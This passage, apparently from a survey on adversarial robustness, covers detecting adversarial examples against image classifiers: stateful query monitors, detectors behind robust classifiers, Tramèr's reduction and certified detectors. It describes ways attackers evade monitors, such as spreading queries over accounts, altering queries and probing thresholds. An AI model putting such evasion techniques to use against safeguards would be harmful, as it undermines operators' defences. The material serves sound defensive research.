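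For each account, the monitor stores a compact fingerprint of every recent query, with similar images getting similar fingerprints. When a new query arrives, the monitor finds the closest stored fingerprints and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the account, and the operator can block the user before the search for an adversarial input is finished. The threshold must be low enough to allow legitimate near-copies, such as successive frames of a video or repeated photographs of the same object.

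Checking the query history for near-copies fails when the attacker can search without querying the system. This can take little outside knowledge. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute only on the half of the data that the defender had not used, and with it they fooled the MNIST classifier that has the extra class 98% of the time. Such an attacker sends each image once, in its final form, so the history contains no series of near-copies.

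Attackers who need queries can spread them over many accounts, or crop, rotate or recolour each query so that its fingerprint changes. In later tests of stateful monitors, attackers who knew about the monitor could often evade it. They took larger steps between queries, used rejections to learn about the threshold, and adjusted the search until its queries were far enough apart. These measures require extra queries or accounts, so a stateful monitor can make an attack harder even when it doesn't prevent it.

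## What adversarial training changes for a monitor

When someone attacks an ordinary image classifier, it mislabels almost every altered image, so a monitor that detects alterations also detects errors. A robust classifier, meaning one with adversarial training, labels many altered images correctly, so detecting alterations and detecting errors become separate tasks. A monitor may do well at one and badly at the other.

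### Altered images and wrong answers

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then attacked both versions with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.36% | 0.22% |
| Adversarial | 82.67% | 53.58% |

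Of 10,000 attacked images, the ordinary classifier gets 22 right, so a monitor that recognises every attacked image also catches practically every error. The robust classifier gets 5,358 right and 4,642 wrong, and only the errors can do harm. By definition, robust risk with detection is the same whether the monitor rejects or passes the other 5,358. But a monitor scored on telling attacked images from clean ones still loses marks for each of the 5,358 it passes.

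Adversarial training also raises the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels, from 4.64% to 17.33%, and a monitor that detects only tampering lets all of these errors through. Pang and colleagues conclude that a monitor behind a robust classifier should reject the inputs that the classifier is likely to mislabel, whether or not anyone altered them. An operator who wants to block attackers' accounts still has a reason to look for tampering, because even a failed attempt is evidence of an attack.

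### Larger changes are easier to see

Detection should work better behind a robust classifier, mainly because the attacker has to change the image more. Tests with a fixed perturbation budget partly hide this advantage, since the attacker can make the largest allowed change against either a robust or a standard classifier. The advantage should appear when the attacker chooses how much to change the image and large changes risk detection by the monitor.

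Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe this trade-off, but for a different kind of attack. Their attacker adds poisoned points to the training data of LASSO, a linear model that gives many of its inputs a weight of zero. They repeated an earlier attack and found that it pushed the poisoned point to the edge of the permitted region. A point there does the most damage, but it lies so far from the real data that a simple outlier test finds it. They then gave the attacker a new objective:

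$$W'(x_c) = W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here $W$ is the damage done by the poisoned point $x_c$, $\Lambda$ measures how much the point stands out, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about being noticed. In one version, $\Lambda$ is zero up to a chosen distance from the nearest real data point and infinite beyond that distance, so the attacker does as much damage as possible within it. None of this involves image networks or adversarial training, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

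*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The monitor records the strength of each wave in each colour channel and passes these numbers to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. AutoAttack's changes look scattered in the image but leave a consistent pattern among the frequencies.

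The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for the version that sees only the image. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of crafted images caught, but not false-positive rates. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from those scores, assuming the test contained equal numbers of clean and crafted images, as the scores suggest.

| Budget ε | Images that fool the classifier | Miss rate | False-positive rate (derived) | Images that fool both |
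|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 4% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 28% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 41% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 41% | 5.8% |

Stronger attacks fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect. At a budget of 8/255, every attack fools the classifier, and the monitor catches them all. At 1/255, attacks fool the classifier only half as often, yet more images get past the whole system than at any other budget in the table. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the attacker's best budget is also 1/255, at which 43.6% of the images fool both components. The monitor also flags two in five clean images, so a defender could hardly use it.

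The classifier in this experiment had ordinary training, so the results in the table don't directly apply to robust classifiers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2022 follow-up by Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, also used a network trained without any robustness measures. It added attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier instead of using up a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10 the monitor caught every AutoAttack image in the test, but it did about as well as guessing against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, missing 53% and 43% of their images respectively.

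Adversarial training might help here. If a robust classifier resists tiny changes, the attacker has to use larger ones, which this monitor detects well. This would work only if attacks on robust classifiers left the same frequency pattern and the attacker couldn't remove it. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues listed combining detection with adversarial training as an open question. In June of that year, the top classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labelled 92.23% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 66.56% under attack at 8/255. A monitor behind it would have had to catch attacks on the roughly 26% of images that the classifier labelled correctly only when they were clean.

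### Stable responses and irregular classes

Adversarial training may also make detection harder. Many statistical monitors measure instability, and adversarial training teaches the network to respond only slightly to small changes in the pixels. The noise test of Roth and colleagues, for example, relies on class scores that shift sharply when noise is added to a crafted image. If the scores hardly move for any image, the test has little to measure. Distance-based monitors have a similar problem, because if the features of an altered dog image barely move, they stay close to those of ordinary dog images.

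The same stability also makes it harder for the attacker to move the dog's features in among those of real cats. Stability therefore weakens the monitor's signal but also makes a normal signal harder to fake, and we can't tell from this argument alone which effect is larger.

Pang and colleagues found a different problem. When they plotted the features of both kinds of network in two dimensions, the robust network's features were much more irregularly distributed. This is consistent with the argument from stability, because a network's features can change little when any one image is altered even if the features of a whole class are spread over an irregularly shaped region.

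Monitors that assume simple shapes do worse on shapes like these. The Mahalanobis monitor, which uses a single covariance matrix for all classes, had a below-chance AUC of 0.461 behind the robust classifier. When Pang and colleagues gave each class its own matrix, the AUC rose to 0.589. These results are better evidence than the plot, since reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can create or hide irregularities.

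### What monitors catch behind a robust classifier

Those two AUCs come from a comparison of several monitors on CIFAR-10, all behind an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Every test image is attacked with a budget of 8/255, 100 search steps and ten restarts. The attacks target only the classifier.

The positive case is an attacked image that the classifier labels correctly, so the AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a random image of this kind a higher confidence score than a random mislabelled attacked image. The AUC is computed without clean images, so it does not measure how well the monitor separates attacked images from clean ones. The last column gives the accuracy on the images the monitor accepts, at a threshold that rejects at most 5% of the correctly labelled images.

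| Monitor | AUC | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one shared matrix | 0.461 | 52.67% |
| Kernel density | 0.588 | 53.12% |
| Mahalanobis, one matrix per class | 0.589 | 53.88% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.607 | 54.35% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.660 | 54.92% |
| SelectiveNet | 0.730 | 56.41% |
| Energy score | 0.763 | 57.04% |
| Confidence | 0.768 | 57.30% |
| Pang and colleagues' trained rejector | 0.776 | 58.21% |

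The first five monitors compute statistics on the features of an already trained classifier. SelectiveNet and the energy score involve extra training. SelectiveNet adds an output that determines whether the classifier answers, and the energy method trains the class scores to also measure how familiar an input is. Confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class.

This test measures how well the feature statistics find errors, but their inventors built them to find altered inputs, so their low scores do not prove that they can no longer detect tampering. Even on clean images, their AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones range from 0.453 to 0.712, compared with 0.857 for confidence. Pang and colleagues tried local intrinsic dimensionality with between 100 and 2,000 neighbours, and its AUC on attacked images stayed between 0.590 and 0.661, so bad settings do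 not explain the low scores.

Most usefully, adversarial training keeps the classifier's confidence informative under attack, so it can serve as a monitor without any additional component. Pang and colleagues found this confidence well calibrated, with roughly 70% of attacked images labeled correctly when the confidence is about 70%. An ordinary classifier's confidence is worthless under attack because the attack produces wrong answers with very high confidence. Rejecting its least confident images changes the accuracy from 0.22% to 0.18%.

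With an AUC of 0.768, the monitor still misses most errors. Suppose that under the ten-step attack from the start of the section, the threshold rejects exactly 5% of the 5,358 correctly labelled images, leaving 5,090. Pang and colleagues report 57.23% accuracy on the answered images, so the system answers about 8,894 images and gets 3,804 of them wrong. The monitor therefore catches 838 of the 4,642 errors, or 18%.

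The trained rejector does only slightly better, and not in every case. With a larger network and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it reached an AUC of 0.698, compared with 0.712 for the energy score.

The result also depends strongly on what the attack returns when it fails. AutoAttack returns an altered image only if the alteration turns a correct label into a wrong one, and otherwise returns the original. Every correctly labelled image is therefore unaltered. Of the mislabelled ones, about a third are clean images that the classifier got wrong anyway, and the rest are altered. On this mixture, the trained rejector raised the accuracy from 48.62% on all images to 84.32% on the answered ones. By the same arithmetic as before, it caught about 83% of the errors. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 18%, because a monitor can catch most errors in this test just by telling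 altered images from clean ones.

The ranking of training methods can also change with the attack. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, trains the network to be less confident on crafted images. With confidence as the monitor, its accuracy on the clean images it answered was 92.44%, compared with 86.52% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 51.68% against the attack used for the table, and to 34.21% against an attack that tries each of the nine wrong labels in turn. Standard adversarial training combined with the trained rejector fell only from 58.21% to 56.18% between the same two attacks.

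An older approach, ATRO (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), builds rejection into adversarial training by training the classifier and a rejector together, with a loss that enforces a safety margin for both. In Pang and colleagues' test, its AUC was 0.654 and its accuracy on answered images was only 36.04%. They criticise the design for not using the classifier's confidence, which is already available. But they were comparing ATRO with their own method, and their version of it reached only 73.42% even on clean images, so the classifier itself was weak, regardless of the rejector.

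### Estimating the probability of the correct label

Pang and colleagues' rejector starts from what they call the true confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives a picture of a dog 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its confidence is 0.7 and its true confidence is 0.2. No monitor can observe the true confidence, but one that could would raise the accuracy on answered images from 53.58% to 88.75% under the ten-step attack, at the same 5% rejection rate for correctly labelled images.

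Since the true confidence requires the correct label, the rejector learns to estimate it. A small network reads the classifier's features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, which scales down the confidence:

$$R(x) = \Big(\max_{l} f(x)[l]\Big)\cdot A(x)$$

Here $f(x)[l]$ is the probability of class $l$. During adversarial training, an extra loss pulls $R$ towards the true confidence on the crafted images. The ideal value of $A$ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for the dog above and 1 for a correctly labelled image.

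Pang and colleagues prove that confidence and true confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, together separate right answers from wrong ones. Among images with a confidence above 1/2, if the predicted label is right, the true confidence equals the confidence and so also exceeds 1/2. If the predicted label is wrong, the correct class gets at most the remaining probability, which is less than 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 on the true confidence therefore makes no mistakes on these images.

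If the estimate $A$ is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, a threshold of 1/2 on $R$ still separates correct from incorrect predictions among all images whose confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). For example, if $A$ is off by at most 0.1, ξ is 0.2 and the confidence has to exceed about 0.56.

The guarantee requires the estimate to be accurate for the crafted image, which the attacker chooses. If the attacker finds an alteration for which $A$ is badly wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the operator can't check the error without the correct label. Pang and colleagues say about half of attacked images benefit from the guarantee. The results in the table use $R$ alone, without the confidence threshold that the theorem needs.

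They also attacked the classifier and rejector together, using five combined loss functions with 500 steps each at the usual budget of 8/255. They report that the rejector still outperformed the other monitors. In another experiment, they looked for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier and also gives the image a monitor score above the median for training images. The table shows the ℓ∞ size of this change on CIFAR-10, in steps of 1/255.

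| Monitor | To fool the classifier | To fool both |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 14.30 | 30.48 |
| Energy score | 14.70 | 37.54 |
| Trained rejector | 14.99 | 38.58 |

With the trained rejector, the attacker needs a change 2.6 times as large, about 15% of the full range of pixel values. The ℓ2 size of the change roughly doubles, from about 0.93 to 1.81.

This doesn't necessarily mean that monitors benefit from the robust classifier. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density on MNIST used the same median criterion, and the ℓ2 change nearly doubled there too. The comparison is rough because the data and monitors differ, but it doesn't suggest that adversarial training increases the extra change needed to evade a monitor. The median is also a demanding standard for the attacker. A monitor that must accept 95% of legitimate images needs a much looser threshold, which a smaller change would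 satisfy.

### Training the monitor against attacks

Defenders can also apply adversarial training to the monitor and leave the classifier alone. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector for each class. When the classifier outputs "cat", the cat detector decides whether the image really looks like a clean cat. The detector $h_k$ for class $k$, with weights $\theta_k$, minimises

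$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\setminus k}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(h_k(x+\delta;\theta_k),0)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\Big[L(h_k(x;\theta_k),1)\Big]$$

The first term takes images from every class except the detector's own, $D_{\setminus k}$, alters each within the budget to bring the detector as close as possible to accepting it, and trains the detector to output 0. The second term trains the detector to output 1 for clean images of its own class, $D_k$. The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only images from other classes. It also includes alterations that would not fool the classifier, so the detector is trained against a less constrained attacker than it will face in use.

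On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the first two detectors had AUCs of 0.923 and 0.955 against the 40-step attack used to train them. With 500 steps, the AUCs fell only to 0.920 and 0.950. They measure how well a detector separates clean images of its own class from altered images of other classes, so they are not comparable with the 0.776 of Pang and colleagues' rejector. Robustness depended a good deal on details of the search, and the step size with which Mądry and colleagues had trained their robust classifier did not make these detectors robust.

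Testing the complete system was harder. Yin and colleagues first combined the classifier and the detectors in one loss function, but the search got stuck, with the classifier's label flipping back and forth while the detector kept rejecting the image. They then used a simpler attack that targeted the classifier until it gave a wrong label, then targeted the detectors. This attack was stronger, so testing with only the first would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

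The gains were moderate. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, attackers needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.5 to evade detection completely, up from 1.1 for the best detector in Carlini and Wagner's study. Yin and colleagues also used the detectors as a classifier by choosing the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its error under attack on CIFAR-10 was similar to that of the robust classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which mislabelled 53.11% of attacked images. When they kept an ordinary classifier and used the detectors only to reject images, they could match ordinary accuracy on clean images, but considerably more attacks succeeded.

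Lapid and colleagues report far better results for RADAR, their method for training a single detector. The detector is a standard image network that labels each input as clean or adversarial. In each round of training, an attacker with full access alters images to fool both the classifier, which stays fixed, and the current detector. The detector then trains on these images and clean ones.

The attack's two aims conflict, and RADAR borrows two solutions from Bryniarski and colleagues (2021). The selective version works only on whichever component the image doesn't yet fool. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that runs along the other aim's gradient, so progress on one aim undoes less of the other. The table gives averages over six detectors at a budget of 16/255, with success rates measured at a 5% false-positive rate.

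| Data | Measure, orthogonal attack | Before RADAR | After RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Successful attacks | 84% | 1% |
| 50 classes of ImageNet | AUC | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 50 classes of ImageNet | Successful attacks | 98% | 0% |

Before this training, the same detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against an attack aimed only at the classifier. Lapid and colleagues stress that the classifier keeps its clean accuracy because it isn't retrained. At this threshold, though, the whole system rejects one clean image in twenty.

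One of their own findings casts doubt on the near-perfect scores. As they increased the attacker's budget, detection generally improved and fewer attacks succeeded. At small budgets, up to 17% of orthogonal attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet got through. But any change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best possible attack can't become weaker as the budget grows. If the measured attack becomes weaker, the search must be missing changes that would have worked.

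Pang and colleagues ran a similar check on their classifier without rejection. As it should, its accuracy under attack fell as the perturbation limit grew, from 54.40% at 8/255 to 19.80% at 32/255 and 0.95% at 128/255.

Other details of RADAR fit the same suspicion. After the training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value within a few steps. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but a stuck search would produce the same result. Their search also changed pixel values in coarse steps of 0.03, almost half the budget. Most detectors kept an AUC of at least 0.99 with classifiers they had not trained with, which could mean that they recognise crafted images in general or only the traces of this particular search.

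The classifiers in these experiments all had ordinary training, and their accuracy under attack was below 6%. RADAR therefore does not show how an adversarially trained monitor would perform behind an adversarially trained classifier. Lapid and colleagues note that tailored attacks have fooled detectors even when the classifier was robust.

The teams that developed RADAR and the asymmetrical detectors described here also ran the tests of them, and developers' tests of their own defences have a poor record even when they use adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning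 to each defence.

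## Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can turn it into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, with no reject option and no extra training data. Researchers can therefore check a claim about a detector without running an attack, by judging whether the classifier it implies is plausible, because they know much better what is achievable in classification. However, the classifier may take impossibly long to run.

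### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose inputs are points on a line and only two are clean, a cat at 0 and a dog at 4. A detector (the classifier and monitor together) labels these two points correctly and rejects everything else. To get a wrong label for the cat, an attacker has to move it to 4, so the detector is safe against any change smaller than 4.

If the system must always answer, it can give each input the label of the nearest accepted point. A cat that the attacker moves to 1.9 is closer to 0 and gets the right label, while a cat moved to 2.1 is labeled "dog". The classifier is right for all changes smaller than 2, which is half the detector's distance.

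Tramèr's construction works for any detector. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and outputs the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, it outputs a random label.

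To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean input $x$ with correct label $y$. This means it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of $x$. The attacker submits some $\hat{x}$ within ε/2 of $x$.

If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that can be from $x$:

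$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\;\le\;\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

So $x'$ also has the label $y$, and the classifier is right. It can fail only on inputs where the detector fails too, which gives

$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon/2}(f_{\text{clf}})\;\le\;R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}(f_{\text{det}})$$

The proof depends on counting the rejection of a clean input as a failure, since otherwise the search might find nothing. The classifier copies every label the detector gives, so clean accuracy does not fall.

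The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can move up to 4 steps either way, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The same halving occurs in coding theory. If the only valid messages are 0000 and 1111, a receiver can detect up to three flipped digits, because turning one valid message into the other takes four flips. It can correct only one flipped digit by choosing the nearest valid message, because two flips leave the received message equally close to both. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the transmission errors.

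Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors as well. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that any classifier with a low clean error has a robust risk of at least some value β at distance ε. A detector with an equally low clean error can't have a risk below β at 2ε, because it would yield a classifier that breaks this limit. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but his theorem only supports 2ε.)

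### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. On the line, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 2 becomes a detector that rejects nearly everything between 0 and 4.

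Suppose this detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label, where $\hat{x}$ lies within ε of the clean input $x$. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust at $x$. Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof requires a midpoint, which always exists for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances between images.

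Building a detector from a robust classifier lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects a clean image whenever a change of ε/2 could alter the classifier's label, even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly. Its clean accuracy therefore drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Pang and colleagues labelled 8,267 of 10,000 clean images correctly, but only 5,358 under attack. A detector built from it would reject about 2,900 clean images that the network labels correctly.

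Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. They treated binary classification as a hypothesis test and proved that making a classifier that can abstain more robust worsens its ordinary performance, regardless of the rule it uses to abstain.

Even so, a reject option can be worth having. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers that Tramèr knew of reached about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the leading classifiers of the time reached about two thirds at 8/255. By the converse, a detector could reach 79% at 8/255 if it had unlimited computing time and were allowed to reject many clean images.

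### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether a claim is plausible. Miller and colleagues (2019) had reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to a robust accuracy of 75% with detection, at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, these results imply that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% at that distance.

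Tramèr argues that the implied classifier's accuracy would be surprising even though it is impossibly slow, because nobody knows how to turn computing time into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones, which suggests that the limit is a lack of data. The construction adds no data, and it uses its unlimited computing time only to classify inputs, not in training. This is an argument from experience rather than a proof, and Tramèr acknowledges that unlimited computing does help for some artificial data. But it leaves two main possibilities when someone claims to have built a robust detector. Either the claim is wrong, or the detector's inventors have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

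Few papers report the robust risk with detection, so Tramèr estimates it from the figures they do report:

$$R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the miss rate, and $R$ is the classifier's error on clean images. The system can fail on an image because the monitor flags the clean version or misses the attack, or because the classifier mislabels the clean version. The risk is the sum of the three rates if no image fails in more than one way. If some images do, the true risk is smaller and the implied claim is even stronger.

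Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a clean error of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-positive rate of at most 20% for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 distance of 4. These add up to 44%, so the claim implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier had 10%. They had tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but evidently not with strong ones. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often submit a real 7 in place of a 1, which no detector can recognise as tampering.

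The table shows seven of the fourteen detectors in Tramèr's survey, including several from earlier sections. The claimed accuracies are lower bounds from the formula or from the papers themselves.

| Detector | Data | Detector's budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
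| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The reported results for twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a more robust classifier than any then known. Tramèr treats those results as claims about worst-case robustness, although most of the detectors' inventors had tested them only against fixed attacks. He also chose only papers whose results he could convert, which excluded those that report only an AUC. Twelve in fourteen is therefore not an estimate for the whole field.

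The noise test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two exceptions, but the mimicry attack of Hosseini and colleagues defeated it almost completely. The check can show that a claim is implausible, but a detector that passes it may still be useless.

Tramèr's comparison figures also date from 2021 and 2022, and some of the classifiers they are based on are from 2019. Anyone who applies the check today needs current figures, because a given claim about detection becomes less surprising as classifiers improve.

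### Certified detectors

The robustness figures for some defences don't depend on the strength of an attack. A certified classifier comes with a method that can prove, for a particular image, that no change within the budget alters its label. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, enclose all the outputs the network could produce under the allowed changes in a larger, simpler region and check that the label is the same throughout. If the check fails for a new image, the system flags it. This catches every image crafted within the budget to change the label, because the region also contains the network's output for the original image, which has a different label. Because the region is larger than necessary, the check also fails for some harmless images. The method is an efficient approximation of the detector in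 Tramèr's converse.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, instead trained a network with an extra "abstain" class. Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest possible values of each unit, layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that doubles the first and subtracts the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The network passes if, for every allowed change and every wrong class, either the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high as the wrong one.

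Tramèr compares this detector with the best certified classifier without a reject option, by Zhang and colleagues (2020). On CIFAR-10, the detector has a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The classifier has 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Rejection thus lets the system tolerate changes about twice as large with similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts. Tramèr considers the theorem less informative here, because with unlimited computing time anyone could certify a robust classifier by trying every allowed change. A much better but very slow certified classifier would therefore not be surprising.

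In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) added several abstain classes. They illustrate the benefit with a one-dimensional example in which clean inputs cluster around 0 and crafted inputs around −10 and 10. A linear network with one abstain class can draw only one boundary, so it misses the crafted inputs on one side and has an error of 34%. With two abstain classes, it can separate the crafted inputs on both sides from the clean ones, and the error falls below 10%.

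An additional layer could merge several abstain classes into one, so a deeper network with a single abstain class can make the same decisions. But the deeper network is harder to certify because interval bounds become looser with every layer. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −0.2 and 0.2.

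Extra abstain classes don't help if they all learn to catch the same inputs. Without a countermeasure, a small network did worse on CIFAR-10 with ten abstain classes than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore penalise the network during training if any abstain class contributes too little. The table shows the errors of their larger networks on CIFAR-10. The last row uses the same networks as the row above, but with a slower proof method that gives tighter bounds.

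| Method | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Certified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no abstain class | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| Several abstain classes, tighter proof | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

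At 8/255, the extra classes lower the certified error by about two points and raise the clean error by one. The remaining four points come from the better proof, which Baharlouei and colleagues did not apply to the large network with one abstain class.

At 16/255, the certified error with several abstain classes is lower than the clean error. This is impossible under Tramèr's definition, which counts every clean failure towards the robust risk. Baharlouei and colleagues must be counting some rejected clean images as successes. By Tramèr's definition, the risk in the last two rows is at least 66.25%, so the improvement over the 67.92% for one abstain class is at most 1.7 points, rather than the 3.4 and 5.1 points implied by the table. If Sheikholeslami and colleagues counted in the same way, as the condition for passing suggests, the 37% in Tramèr's comparison is also too favourable.

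A second inconsistency appears at 8/255. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 60.29% of images against a network with several abstain classes, which is more than the certified error of 57.55%. Certified error is an upper bound on the success rate of any attack, so the two figures must come from different networks or different ways of counting.

These systems also get more than half of the clean images wrong. With one abstain class at 16/255, the clean error is 66.37% and attacks add less than two points, so the proofs mostly cover a classifier that is too inaccurate for most uses.

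### Charging for unnecessary rejections

Robust risk with detection does not penalize rejecting a barely altered image. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023), confidence-calibrated adversarial training rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and reached a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. But for 99.30% of the digits, it rejected at least one altered version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

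Stratified rejection sets the loss for rejecting an image according to how much the image has changed. A wrong label has a loss of 1, and so does rejecting a clean image. The loss for rejecting an image at distance $r$ from the clean one falls or stays the same as $r$ grows. In one version, it is 1 up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond that. In another, it is $(1-r/\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $t=2$, the second version gives a loss of 0.56 for rejecting an image that has changed by 2/255, and 0.06 for a change of 6/255. The total robust loss is the average, over clean images, of the highest loss an attacker can cause.

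Since applications differ in what a rejection costs, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, they measure

$$R_{\varepsilon}^{\text{rej}}(f,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\;\vee\max_{d(x,x'')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The symbol ∨ means "or". The system must correctly label every input perturbed by up to αε, and it may reject inputs perturbed by more than that. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's robust risk with detection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust risk, in which every rejection counts as an error.

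Suppose a cat is at 0 on a line and a dog is at 4. A classifier switches labels at 2, and the system rejects everything between 1 and 3. The system labels the cat correctly for changes below 1, and an attacker needs a change of 3 to get a wrong label. Widening the rejection zone to between 0.5 and 3.5 makes these distances 0.5 and 3.5. They add up to 4 whenever the zone is centered at 2, so increasing the change an attacker needs reduces the change the system tolerates by the same amount.

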